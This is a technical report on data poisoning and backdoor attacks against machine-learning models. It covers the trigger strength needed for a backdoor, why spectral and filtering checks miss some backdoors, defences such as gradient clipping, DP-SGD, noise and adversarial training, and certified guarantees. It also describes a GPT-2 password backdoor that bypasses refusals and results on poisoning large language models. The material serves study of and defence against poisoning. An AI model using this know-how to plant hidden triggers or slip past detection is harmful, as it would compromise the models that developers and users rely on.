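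Flynn and colleagues' setting is also more realistic in other ways. The two classes have different means, μ and −μ, so the model has a real difference to learn. The data can vary more in some directions than in others, and the theory covers logistic regression as well as least squares. The main restriction is that the pattern must be nearly perpendicular to the difference between the class means, even after allowing for the data's covariance. If the class means are zero and the variance is equal in all directions, their least-squares formula reduces to af/(1 + a²f), which supports the halved value.

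Logistic regression also has a peak, because a model that classifies the poisoned examples confidently gets almost no gradient from them. Flynn and colleagues prove that β·v then falls at least as fast as a multiple of log(a)/a. They also observed the peak in a model their theory doesn't cover, an 18-layer ResNet trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% poison.

A stronger training pattern also improved accuracy on clean inputs. If the pattern is weak, the poisoned examples look like ordinary −1 examples with the wrong label, so the model relies less on the real difference between the classes. A strong pattern lets the model fit the wrong labels without changing its other weights. The size of the useful weights affects accuracy because the predictions also contain noise. In a calculation based on CIFAR-10, with p/n ≈ 0.32, this noise made up about 20% of the variance of the predictions. A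 theory that assumes unlimited data has no such noise, so it does not predict the improvement.

### A minimum strength

When the classes really differ, a weak pattern is not enough to change the model's average prediction. An ordinary input from the −1 class already has a negative prediction, and the pattern has to overcome it. For least squares without a penalty, with variance 1 in every direction and equally strong patterns in training and testing, the formulas of Flynn and colleagues imply that the average prediction becomes positive only if

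a² > (1 − 2f)‖μ‖² / [f(1 + (1 − f)‖μ‖²)].

Suppose ‖μ‖ = 2, so that the best linear classifier is right 97.7% of the time.

| Poison fraction | Minimum strength |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 |
| 5% | 3.9 |
| 1% | 8.9 |
| 0.1% | 28 |

At 5% poison, the pattern must be about as long as the distance between the two class means, which is 4. Cutting the poison fraction tenfold roughly triples the minimum length. A stronger training pattern hardly helps if the test pattern is weak. At 5% poison, the test pattern must be at least 3.85 long even at the best training strength.

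These strengths are in units of the data's standard deviation along the pattern, so if the clean data vary a tenth as much in that direction, the minimum strength is also a tenth as large. Flynn and colleagues prove that, for least squares and a given strength, β·v is largest in the direction in which the data vary least. Experiments with logistic regression and the ResNet gave the same result. An image corner that is nearly always black is therefore a good place for a trigger, because the clean examples do little to keep the model's weights there small.

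### Looking for the pattern in trained models

Granziol and Flynn first tested their theory on MNIST with linear regression. They began with a model that could not use the poisoned pixel, then added that pixel as a new feature x. If e lists the model's errors before the addition, and x⊥ is the part of x that the other features cannot reproduce, the new weight is

x·e / ‖x⊥‖².

Poisoned examples have large errors because their labels are wrong. If the pixel is bright only in those examples, x·e is large and so is the new weight. The formula also predicts how much the mean squared error falls. For a one-pixel trigger in 10% of the data, the predicted decrease was 0.850429 and the actual decrease was 0.850399. This match tests the calculation more than the theory, because the formula is an identity for least squares.

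They then trained a softmax classifier on the same digits, putting a small cross in 10% of the images that did not show a zero and relabelling those images as zeros. Accuracy on clean images was 87.75%, compared with 88.24% without poison. Adding the cross to test images that both models had classified correctly made the poisoned model classify 79.8% of them as zeros. The cross was clearly visible in the top eigenvector of the poisoned model's input Hessian, and the second eigenvector looked like the clean model's top eigenvector. The Hessian with respect to the parameters changed much less, because for a linear model it depends mainly on the covariance of the data, which a small pattern in a few examples barely changes.

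Deep networks are harder to predict. On CIFAR-10, a 110-layer residual network gave very different results when trained at three times the learning rate.

| Poison fraction | Success, lower learning rate | Success, higher learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.38% | 77.24% |
| 0.3% | 70.54% | 90.24% |
| 1% | 90.22% | 95.38% |
| 3% | 96.38% | 97.70% |
| 10% | 97.94% | 98.64% |

The regression model has no learning rate, so it cannot explain the difference at 0.1%. It also predicts that success rises in proportion to f when f is small, but at the lower learning rate, tripling the poison raised success about thirtyfold. A sudden rise is easier to understand if the poison has to overcome what the model has learned from real images, as in the minimum-strength calculation. The lower learning rate also reduced the classifier's accuracy on clean images, to about 85% from 89%.

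As the researchers reduced the amount of poison in the CIFAR-10 network, the pattern disappeared from the top eigenvector well before the attack stopped working. The same happened with ImageNet. A clean-looking eigenvector is therefore weak evidence that a network has no backdoor.

A small test on GPT-2, a language model from 2019, was also ambiguous. Granziol and Flynn fine-tuned it so that a password in the prompt would make it answer questions it should refuse. Half the training examples contained the password. They ranked the text fragments in the model's vocabulary by their size in the top eigenvector. The password's five fragments rose from below 30,000th place to between 57th and 97th. But the top-ranked fragment was about 40 times as large as any of them, so a defender who did not know the password would probably have missed it.

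### Why an effective pattern can have little curvature

The kernel model of Granziol, in which a triggered input lies at distance r from the cluster of poisons and similarity falls off on a scale ℓ, offers an explanation for the missing signs. If there are m poisons with target label 1, they shift the prediction at the triggered input by

s = k₀m / (nλ + m), with k₀ = exp(−r²/2ℓ²).

When m is much smaller than nλ, doubling the number of poisons doubles the shift. With many poisons, the shift levels off at k₀, which is at most 1. The eigenvalue given earlier is then r²s²/ℓ⁴, so doubling a small shift quadruples the curvature. This quadratic law applies to the shift in the prediction, not to the attack's success rate.

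Because of the difference between linear and quadratic growth, an attack can work without showing in the model's gradients. Suppose ℓ = 1 and a clean model has a top eigenvalue of 0.04. At r = 1, the poison's eigenvalue exceeds 0.04 once the shift passes 0.2. At r = 0.1, the near-clone case, the shift would have to pass 2, which is impossible. Linear regression has no near-clone case because its slope is the same everywhere.

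Granziol concludes that these attacks are provably invisible to spectral methods, but the proof omits the part of the Hessian that depends on the prediction's curvature. If a defender measures the loss of a near-clone against its correct label, the error is about s, and the prediction curves downwards by about s/ℓ² in every direction. The omitted term is their product, about −s²/ℓ², which does not vanish as r goes to zero, so the attack still affects the full Hessian. This effect would not identify the trigger, since it is the same in all directions, and a defender would need a triggered input to measure it.

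The evidence for near-clones in real networks comes from their features. In a CIFAR-10 network trained with 1% poison, the average features of clean images from the nine other classes lay between 5.1 and 6.2 units from the average of the target class. Adding the trigger reduced these distances to between 1.1 and 1.8 units, so the network treats triggered images much like members of the target class. However, similar features do not guarantee low curvature, because the input Hessian also depends on how fast the features change with the pixels, and that rate can be high even when two images have similar features.

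The pattern may also appear in an eigenvector that a test doesn't check. In some CIFAR-10 runs with a fixed set of poisoned images, Granziol measured the squared cosine between the pattern and several eigenvectors. With a penalty on the input gradient and 0.8% poison, the best match was the third eigenvector, at 0.67. At 1% poison it was the second, at 0.94, and at 2% the first, at 0.95. A test of only the top eigenvector would have missed the pattern in the first two cases.

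A trigger's visibility to people is a poor predictor of whether this test will detect it. Granziol also tried a warp of the whole image that is hard to see, and the top eigenvector showed a clear grid even when only 0.1% of the data was warped.

### The cost of penalising input gradients

If a backdoor works by making the model sensitive to a few pixels, the victim can try to limit that sensitivity. Granziol adds a term to the training loss that is proportional to κ‖∇ₓL‖², the squared length of the input gradient. He proves that in his kernel model, a larger κ always reduces the effective number of degrees of freedom, a measure of how flexibly the model can fit its training data. He calls the resulting loss of performance an unavoidable trade-off. But the theorem concerns the fit to the training data, and a model that fits that data less closely can sometimes do better on new data.

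The experiments show a drawback. These results are for CIFAR images with 2% poison, random cropping and flipping, and three penalty strengths.

| Penalty κ | Accuracy, 90 passes | Attack success, 90 passes | Accuracy, 450 passes | Attack success, 450 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 80.9% | 82.1% | 84.2% | 88.2% |
| 30,000 | 79.2% | 72.0% | 82.3% | 82.0% |
| 100,000 | 75.2% | 6.6% | 79.1% | 70.7% |

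After 90 passes through the data, the strongest penalty almost stopped the attack, but accuracy was four points lower than with the middle penalty. Training for longer recovered the accuracy but also brought back most of the backdoor. The table only partly supports Granziol's argument that longer training improves the trade-off. The middle penalty with 450 passes gave the same attack success as the weakest with 90, and 1.4 points more accuracy. But the strongest penalty with 450 passes gave almost the same accuracy and attack success as the middle one with 90. The paper's claim to have produced the first networks immune to data poisoning is too strong for these results.

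The attack in this table is also more intrusive than ordinary poisoning because the training program chose again which images to poison each time it loaded them. With 2% poison over 90 passes, about 84% of the eligible images would have carried the trigger at least once. Granziol also tested a fixed set of poisoned images and found broadly similar behaviour, with somewhat lower attack success.

For the kernel model, he shows that the penalty acts like an increase in ℓ, the distance over which inputs count as similar. This makes the near-clone condition, r much smaller than ℓ, easier to satisfy, not harder as he says. If r is 0.5 and ℓ rises from 1 to 2, r/ℓ falls from 0.5 to 0.25, and the eigenvalue for the same shift in the prediction falls to a sixteenth of its previous value. The penalty can still weaken a backdoor by limiting how sharply the model responds to the trigger, but any backdoor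 that survives may be harder to see.

For linear regression, penalising gradients amounts to increasing λ. Granziol and Flynn found that a larger λ can raise the attack's success rate by reducing noise, so the penalty is not a safe defence for every model.

### How long must a single poison be?

In the one-poison theorems of Peinemann and colleagues, the attacker knows the training set size, the regularisation, the maximum length R of a clean input and the maximum size B of a prediction, but none of the clean examples. The attacker picks a random direction and adds one input z of length r in that direction, labelled +1.

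For a linear classifier, the victim minimises

½‖β‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yβ·x).

Suppose training ended with β·z below 1. The poison would still be pulling on the weights, and at the minimum β would equal C times the sum of all the pulls. The poison's own pull contributes Cr² to β·z. In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to every clean input. If no cosine is larger than τ in magnitude, the n clean examples together can subtract at most CnτRr. A prediction below 1 is therefore impossible if r² − nτRr > 1/C, which means

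r > ½ [nτR + √(n²τ²R² + 4/C)].

The attacker triggers the backdoor by adding Bz to an input. The clean input contributes at least −B to the prediction, and Bz contributes at least B, so the prediction is never negative.

With 10,000 clean inputs of length at most 1, 3,072 coordinates and C = 1, a τ of 0.09 is safe with about 99% probability. The theorem then requires the poison to be about 900 times as long as the longest clean input. If clean predictions can reach 5, the test trigger must be 4,500 times as long. The theorem allows for the worst case, in which every clean example opposes the poison as strongly as possible. In practice these effects partly cancel, which helps explain why much shorter poisons worked in the experiments.

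If the clean data are always zero in the chosen direction, like a pixel that is always black, they cannot counteract the poison, and the condition on its length becomes r > 1/√C, regardless of n. With C = 1, the poison is within the length an ordinary input can have. Peinemann and colleagues prove that the poisoned linear model then gives exactly the same predictions on clean inputs as the clean model, so no test on clean data would reveal the backdoor.

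The first result extends to ReLU networks, but under stronger assumptions. The network must be very wide and have no bias terms, its weights must stay close to their random starting values, and the attacker must know how quickly the network's output can change near the poison z. The trigger is again a large multiple of z, so an input x becomes x + cz. Scaling the input of such a network by a positive number scales its output by the same number, so the outputs for x + cz and z + x/c have the same sign. When c is large, x/c is only a small change to z, so the theorem guarantees control over an input that the trigger has almost entirely replaced.

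### Are one large poison and many small ones comparable?

The regression model can put both kinds of attack on one scale. Let the clean data have standard deviation σ along the pattern, and let n be much larger than p. With a penalty λ, and no real difference between the classes, the same calculation as before gives an average response of

a²f / (σ² + λ + a²f).

The response reaches half of its limit when the number of poisoned examples is

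n(σ² + λ) / a².

With 10,000 training examples, a pattern of strength 2 and no penalty, this is 2,500 poisons if σ = 1 and 25 if σ = 0.1. In an unused direction, σ is zero, so the number is nλ/a². If the victim keeps the total penalty nλ fixed while collecting more data, as Peinemann and colleagues assume, this number does not grow with the training set.

This may help explain a surprising result on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters from scratch. About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor at every size, even though the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean data as the smallest. A trigger phrase that rarely occurs in ordinary text resembles an unused direction, because more clean text adds little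 evidence against the backdoor. This is only an analogy, since a language model is very different from linear regression.

For a direction that the clean data do use, the comparison depends on the test pattern. Take σ = 1, no penalty and 10,000 examples. Poisoning 500 of them with a pattern of strength 2 gives a²f = 0.2. Poisoning a single one with strength 44.7 gives the same value and so the same average response, 0.17, if each attacker can use the training strength again at test time. If both can only use a test pattern of strength 2, the 500 small poisons still give 0.17, but the single large one gives 0.0075. (The formula for a single poison is an extrapolation, since the theory for large p and n keeps the poison fraction fixed as the data grow.)

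Making the single poison larger does not solve the problem, because β·v can never exceed √f/2. To match the 500 small poisons with a test pattern of strength 2, an attacker needs at least 278 examples, each with a pattern of strength 6. A large poison can therefore fully replace many small ones only if the attacker can also change the input substantially at test time.

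## Which defences weaken small poisons, and what can be guaranteed?

A small perturbation helps the attacker only if it survives until training and turns the example's gradient in a useful direction. A defender can limit how far any one gradient moves the parameters, disturb the perturbations, or discard suspicious examples. Liu, Yang and Mirzasoleiman (2022) compared such defences in *Friendly Noise against Adversarial Noise*, using an 18-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10. They tested gradient matching and Sleeper Agent, a clean-label backdoor attack that also matches gradients. The attacks altered 1% of the images, changing each pixel value by at most 16.

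| Defence | What it does | Success of gradient matching | Accuracy | Success of Sleeper Agent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 75% | 93.5% | 83.5% | 91.6% |
| DP-SGD | Clips gradients and adds noise to them | 5% | 75.7% | 13.1% | 70.0% |
| Friendly Noise | Adds noise to the images | 0% | 91.5% | 21.5% | 89.8% |
| Adversarial training | Trains on worst-case versions of the images | 60% | 92.0% | – | – |
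| EPIC | Drops examples with isolated gradients | 0% | 90.0% | 23.9% | 89.6% |
| Activation clustering | Drops examples with unusual features | 45% | 87.7% | 15.2% | 72.4% |
| DeepKNN | Drops examples whose nearest neighbours have other labels | 75% | 93.7% | – | – |

The gradient-matching figures come from 20 poisoned datasets, so each dataset accounts for 5 percentage points.

### Limiting each example's gradient

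In *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) found that the parameter gradients of poisoned examples tend to be longer than those of clean ones and to point in different directions. They therefore tried clipping, which shortens any gradient longer than a chosen length C to C.

With step size η and batch size b, a training step subtracts η/b times the sum of the clipped gradients. Each term has length at most C, so by the triangle inequality P poisoned examples in the batch contribute at most

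ηPC/b

to the step, however strong their perturbations are. Replacing P clean examples with poisons can change the step by twice as much, because the clean gradients might have pointed the opposite way. To first order, the poisons' contribution lowers the attacker's loss by at most ηPC‖g‖₂/b. Once a poison's gradient has reached length C, the attacker can gain more only by aiming it better or by adding poisons.

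Clipping limits each step much more than the whole training run. With η = 0.1, C = 1 and b = 100, one poison moves the parameters by at most 0.001 per step. But 500 poisons seen in each of 40 passes make 20,000 contributions, which together can move the parameters by up to 20. In the earlier last-layer example, a change of 0.14 was enough to overturn a prediction.

Experiments by Hong and colleagues show the same weakness. They retrained a logistic regression model on shopping records that included a poison. Clipping reduced the success rate of single-poison attacks from 46.6% to 9.3% and lowered the model's accuracy by less than a tenth. When the attacker could add more poisons, the success rate stayed above 94% at every clipping length, although the average number of poisons needed rose from 1.08 to 5.43.

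DP-SGD, a training method designed for privacy, also adds random noise to the sum of the clipped gradients, with standard deviation σC in each coordinate. If one poison pushes with full length C in the same direction at every step, its total push after T steps is √T/σ times the typical accumulated noise in that direction. With σ = 1, the push is ten times the noise after 100 steps. Masking a persistent poison therefore takes a lot of noise, which also makes it harder for the model to learn from the clean examples. In the shopping task, the model lost 75% of its accuracy when enough noise was added to cut the multi-poison attack's success rate to 7.1%.

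The defence did not help against one older attack on linear models, which added thousands of copies of a few extreme images. When the poisons equalled 40% of the clean data, an undefended model lost 17.8% of its accuracy and a model with tight clipping lost 21.7%. DP-SGD withstood two later attacks, gradient matching and Sleeper Agent, but accuracy fell by about 18 and 22 points (see the table above).

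With enough noise, DP-SGD also guarantees differential privacy, which means that changing one training example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most a fixed factor, apart from a small allowance for failure. Suppose the factor is e, about 2.72, and an attack would succeed 1% of the time on clean data. Ignoring the allowance, changing three examples could raise its success rate to at most about 20%, but with five the bound exceeds 100% and so sets no limit. Many of the settings that Hong and colleagues tested had too little noise for a meaningful privacy guarantee, so their results only show how well DP-SGD worked against particular attacks.

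### Disturbing the perturbation

Friendly Noise is based on an observation by Liu and colleagues, who plotted the gradient-matching objective for one image while varying its perturbation in two random directions. Good matches lay in narrow valleys, and adding the matched perturbation raised the image's own training loss to a sharp local peak. Liu and colleagues explain that an attacker with a small perturbation budget has to find a place where the gradient changes quickly. The high loss is unsurprising because confidently classified images contribute almost no gradient.

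If a poison's gradient matches the attacker's gradient g only in a narrow region around the poison, moving the poison slightly should destroy the match. A first-order calculation shows that random noise is a weak defence without this narrowness. The best perturbation of size ε changes the inner product of the two gradients by ε‖Jᵀg‖₁, whereas random-sign noise of the same size typically changes it by only ε‖Jᵀg‖₂. If all 3,072 coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image matter equally, the noise has about 1/55 of the poison's effect. Even noise twice as large as the poison's perturbation would hardly disturb a match that depended linearly on the pixels.

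In the experiments, random noise of size 32, twice the poison's budget, reduced the success of gradient matching from 75% to between 0% and 5%. This supports the sharp-region explanation, but training on noisy images also makes a network less sensitive to fine detail, and the experiments do not separate the two explanations.

The full defence combines two kinds of noise. After five passes through the data, the defender computes for each image a large change, of at most 16 per pixel value, that barely alters the network's predicted probabilities. This "friendly" noise then stays fixed, while the defender adds fresh random noise in every pass. With poison budgets of 8 and 16, the defence cut the success rate of gradient matching from 50% and 75%, respectively, to zero, and accuracy fell by two points.

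The friendly noise may not be necessary, since uniform random noise alone gave 0% attack success and 91.6% accuracy, about the same as the best combinations. With other random distributions, though, accuracy was two points lower without the friendly noise. The defence was much less successful when the victim retrained only the last layer of an existing network. It cut the success rate of Bullseye Polytope, an attack that matches features in that setting, from 100% to 35%, and lowered accuracy from 92.1% to 79.4%.

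An attacker who knows about the defence can try to adapt to it by making poisons that work on average over a sample of the possible noise patterns. Geiping and colleagues largely overcame random cropping and flipping this way. Liu and colleagues argue that the attacker cannot adapt to their noise because there are too many possible patterns, but the attacker does not have to consider them all. When Liu and colleagues adapted Sleeper Agent in a similar way, its success rate rose from 21.5% to about 31%. The standard errors are 8 to 9 points, so the rise could be chance, but the attack did not fail. An independent attempt to break the defence would be stronger evidence.

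A more recent method removes the perturbations from images before training. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) does this with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to remove noise. The method reduced the success of seven attacks to between 0% and 16% with a negligible loss of accuracy. Its certificate covers poisons with a bounded norm, but the success rates were measured on known attacks.

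### Training on worst-case perturbations

Adversarial training uses the worst version of each image within some distance ε₀. If the attacker has changed an image by δ, the victim therefore minimises

max ℓ(x + δ + v, y; θ) over ‖v‖∞ ≤ ε₀.

When the attacker's change δ is no larger than ε₀, the permitted choices of v include −δ, which restores the clean image. The loss on the clean image therefore cannot exceed the loss that the victim is minimising. This helps explain why adversarial training undid most of the damage from availability noise in tests by Sandoval-Segura and colleagues. The inequality does not cover poisons larger than ε₀ or a target image outside the training set.

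Zhang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Vulnerabilities of Adversarial Learning Algorithm through Poisoning Attacks*, adapted gradient matching to a victim that uses adversarial training. They computed the gradients on a network that was also adversarially trained. They also favoured poisons whose loss was already high, because the victim's search for a higher-loss version would then change them less.

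On CIFAR-10, the attacker changed 4% of the training images by at most 16 per pixel value, while the victim used a radius of 2. The new attack succeeded in 62.5% of trials on an 18-layer ResNet, while ordinary gradient matching succeeded in none. On Tiny ImageNet, with 0.5% of the images poisoned, the new attack succeeded in 97.5% of trials and gradient matching in 32.5%. Neither attack changed the label of an unaltered target on VGG-11, an architecture the attacker had not used to make the poisons.

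The victim's training time also mattered. On one dataset with 1% poison, the new attack never succeeded after 40 passes, but succeeded 62.5% of the time after 60 and every time after 80. This may explain why two studies of ordinary gradient matching under adversarial training got different results. Liu and colleagues trained for 80 passes and found that gradient matching still succeeded 60% of the time, while Zhang and colleagues trained for 40 and found that it failed. The two experiments differ in other settings too.

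Geiping and colleagues adapted adversarial training to data poisoning in 2021. In a comparison by Liu and colleagues, the strongest version of this defence stopped the gradient matching attack in all 20 cases and kept accuracy at 91.3%. It took four and a half hours, compared with 37 minutes for Friendly Noise.

### Removing suspicious examples

To remove poisons, EPIC repeatedly drops training examples whose gradients are far from those of other examples. This stopped the gradient matching attack in every test, but the Sleeper Agent attack still succeeded 23.9% of the time. A different setting lowered that rate to 9.1% but reduced accuracy to 86.2%.

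Feature-based filters can miss gradient-matching poisons entirely, as DeepKNN did. De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, point out that such filters rely on poisons having unusual features in the network's last layer. That assumption is reasonable for attacks that push the poisons' features towards the target's, but gradient matching doesn't need to do this. The filters also flag data that differs from the majority, so they can fail when the attacker poisons a large share of the data.

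De Gaspari and colleagues pass each image through a pretrained network and compare the means and variances of the outputs at many layers with the averages for each class. They drop an image if the closest class doesn't match its label. The method is for victims who reuse the pretrained network's features, and it needs a network that was trained to be robust.

The effectiveness of older filters also depends on the attacker's goal. RONI removes examples that lower the model's accuracy, but a targeted poison can leave overall accuracy unchanged. According to Hong and colleagues, a later targeted attack designed with RONI in mind evaded it.

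### A guarantee from voting

A certificate is a proof that no attack within stated limits, including one not yet invented, can change a prediction. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020) obtains a certificate by training many models on separate parts of the data.

The defender assigns each training example to one of k parts, using only that example's content. A separate model trains on each part, and the models vote on every new input. Suppose 50 models classify an image, with 34 votes for "dog", 12 for "cat" and four for other classes. Each vote that moves from "dog" to "cat" reduces the lead of 22 by two. If "dog" wins ties, the prediction survives any 11 changed votes.

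If the attacker can change only labels, and the assignment to parts doesn't depend on labels, each flipped label affects one model, so the prediction is safe against 11 flips. An altered image can affect two models, because its new content may move it from one part to another. The prediction is therefore safe against five altered images. This guarantee doesn't depend on the size of the perturbation, so a barely visible change counts the same as a complete replacement.

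*On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that the guarantee also covers backdoors, if the trigger would not fool an ensemble trained on unpoisoned data. According to *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), the guarantee extends to connected data such as graphs, as long as changing one item cannot move others between parts.

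The drawback is that each model is trained on only 1/k of the data. To guarantee a prediction against 500 altered CIFAR-10 images, or 1% of the training set, the majority has to survive 1,000 changed votes. That takes at least 2,000 models that all agree, each trained on about 25 images. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, improved on simple voting, but raised the share of certifiable CIFAR-10 predictions by at most 3.87 percentage points.

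Part of the problem is that the proof assumes a single poison can change a model's vote. Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, calculate how many label flips each model can withstand. If every model in the dog example needed three flips to change its vote, the attacker would need 36 flips to change 12 votes, and the guarantee would rise from 11 flips to 35.

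They can do this calculation exactly for two-class networks of infinite width. Such a network behaves like a kernel method in which the similarity Q between two inputs is the average inner product of the output's parameter gradients at those inputs. Q therefore measures gradient alignment before training begins. With strong enough regularisation, every training example gets the same weight whatever the labels are, and the prediction is the sign of

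Σᵢ yᵢ Q(xᵢ, t),

where t is the new input. Flipping a label reverses the sign of one term. The attacker's best strategy is to flip the largest supporting terms first, and the defender can count how many flips that takes. If the terms are 5, 3, 2, −1 and −1, their sum is 8, and flipping the first makes it −2. If eight terms of 1 give the same sum, the attacker needs five flips. A prediction is therefore safer when its support comes from many examples.

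### A guarantee from bounding the parameters

Voting requires the defender to change how the model is trained. *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training* (Sosnin, Müller and colleagues, 2024) instead bounds the parameters that ordinary training could reach. The method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every parameter. At each training step, it bounds the gradient over all parameters within these limits and all permitted poisons, then moves the limits by the worst-case amounts. After training, a prediction is safe if every set of parameters within the limits gives the same answer.

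The one-parameter model from the first section illustrates the difficulty. Suppose the attacker can move the second input from 2 to anywhere between 1.9 and 2.1, and the victim trains from θ = 0 with a step size of 0.1.

| Training steps | Values of θ the attacker can reach | Limits from interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.240 to 0.260 | 0.240 to 0.260 |
| 2 | 0.425 to 0.450 | 0.415 to 0.460 |
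| 5 | 0.760 to 0.763 | 0.681 to 0.845 |
| 10 | 0.920 to 0.965 | 0.604 to 1.278 |
| 15 | 0.953 to 1.021 | −0.189 to 2.120 |

The reachable range stays narrow because training pulls different values of θ together. The calculated limits keep moving apart because each step combines the worst parameter with the worst poison, as if the attacker could choose a new poison every time. After 15 steps, the limits are too far apart to determine the sign of the prediction.

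Sosnin and colleagues get useful guarantees mainly with large batches and short training. Their method usually takes less than twice as long as ordinary training, while a voting defence may need thousands of models. But in their comparison on handwritten digits with flipped labels, their method never gave a better guarantee than voting.

Unlike voting, this certificate gets stronger as perturbations get smaller. In one test, the last part of a network was fine-tuned on retinal scans in batches of 6,000, and the attacker could change pixel values by at most 0.02. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original network's accuracy until the attacker could poison about 500 images (8%) in each batch. The earlier layers were fixed and already robust. The guarantee also covered only average accuracy, so it does not rule out an error on one chosen scan.

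Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues (2025), in *Abstract Gradient Training*, extended the method with bounds that are tighter but take more computation. They describe such certificates as sound but incomplete, meaning that a certified prediction is safe, but a prediction without a certificate may be safe too.

### Certified sizes and successful attacks

These are among the largest certified sizes published for CIFAR-10.

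| Certificate | What the attacker may change | Certified size | Share of training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting, 2020 | Anything | 9 insertions or deletions, for half the test images | 0.018% |
| Voting, 2020 | Labels only | More than 300 flips, for half the test images | 0.6% |
| Voting with exact analysis of each model, 2026 | Labels only | 219 flips, for half the correctly classified test images | 0.44% |
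| One very wide network, 2026 | Labels only | 1,000 flips, for some test images | 2% |

The figure of 219 improves on the 173 flips that Mohgaonkar and colleagues could certify with 1,000 parts instead of ten, but it is still below the 2020 result, which used different models. All the label-flip certificates above also assume clean images, because the defender first learns features from the images without labels. These certificates therefore do not protect against the small pixel changes in most of this report's attacks.

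The first certificate is the one that applies to pixel changes. Altering an image counts as one deletion and one insertion, so a certificate for nine changes covers only four altered images. He et al. succeeded 63% to 71% of the time by altering 100 images, or 0.2% of the training set, with each pixel value changed by at most 16. That is 25 times as many images as the certificate covers, but the attack was on a single network rather than a voting ensemble, so the comparison does not show how many altered images the ensemble could withstand.

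Certificates for language models are newer. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) reports certifying what it calls the validity of more than 90% of outputs, over stretches of at least 20 tokens (words or parts of words), against a poisoning budget of nine. It also certifies an agent's calls to software tools with 0.5% of the data poisoned. Souly and colleagues needed about 250 documents to plant their backdoors, far more than nine, but they used different models and trained them from scratch.
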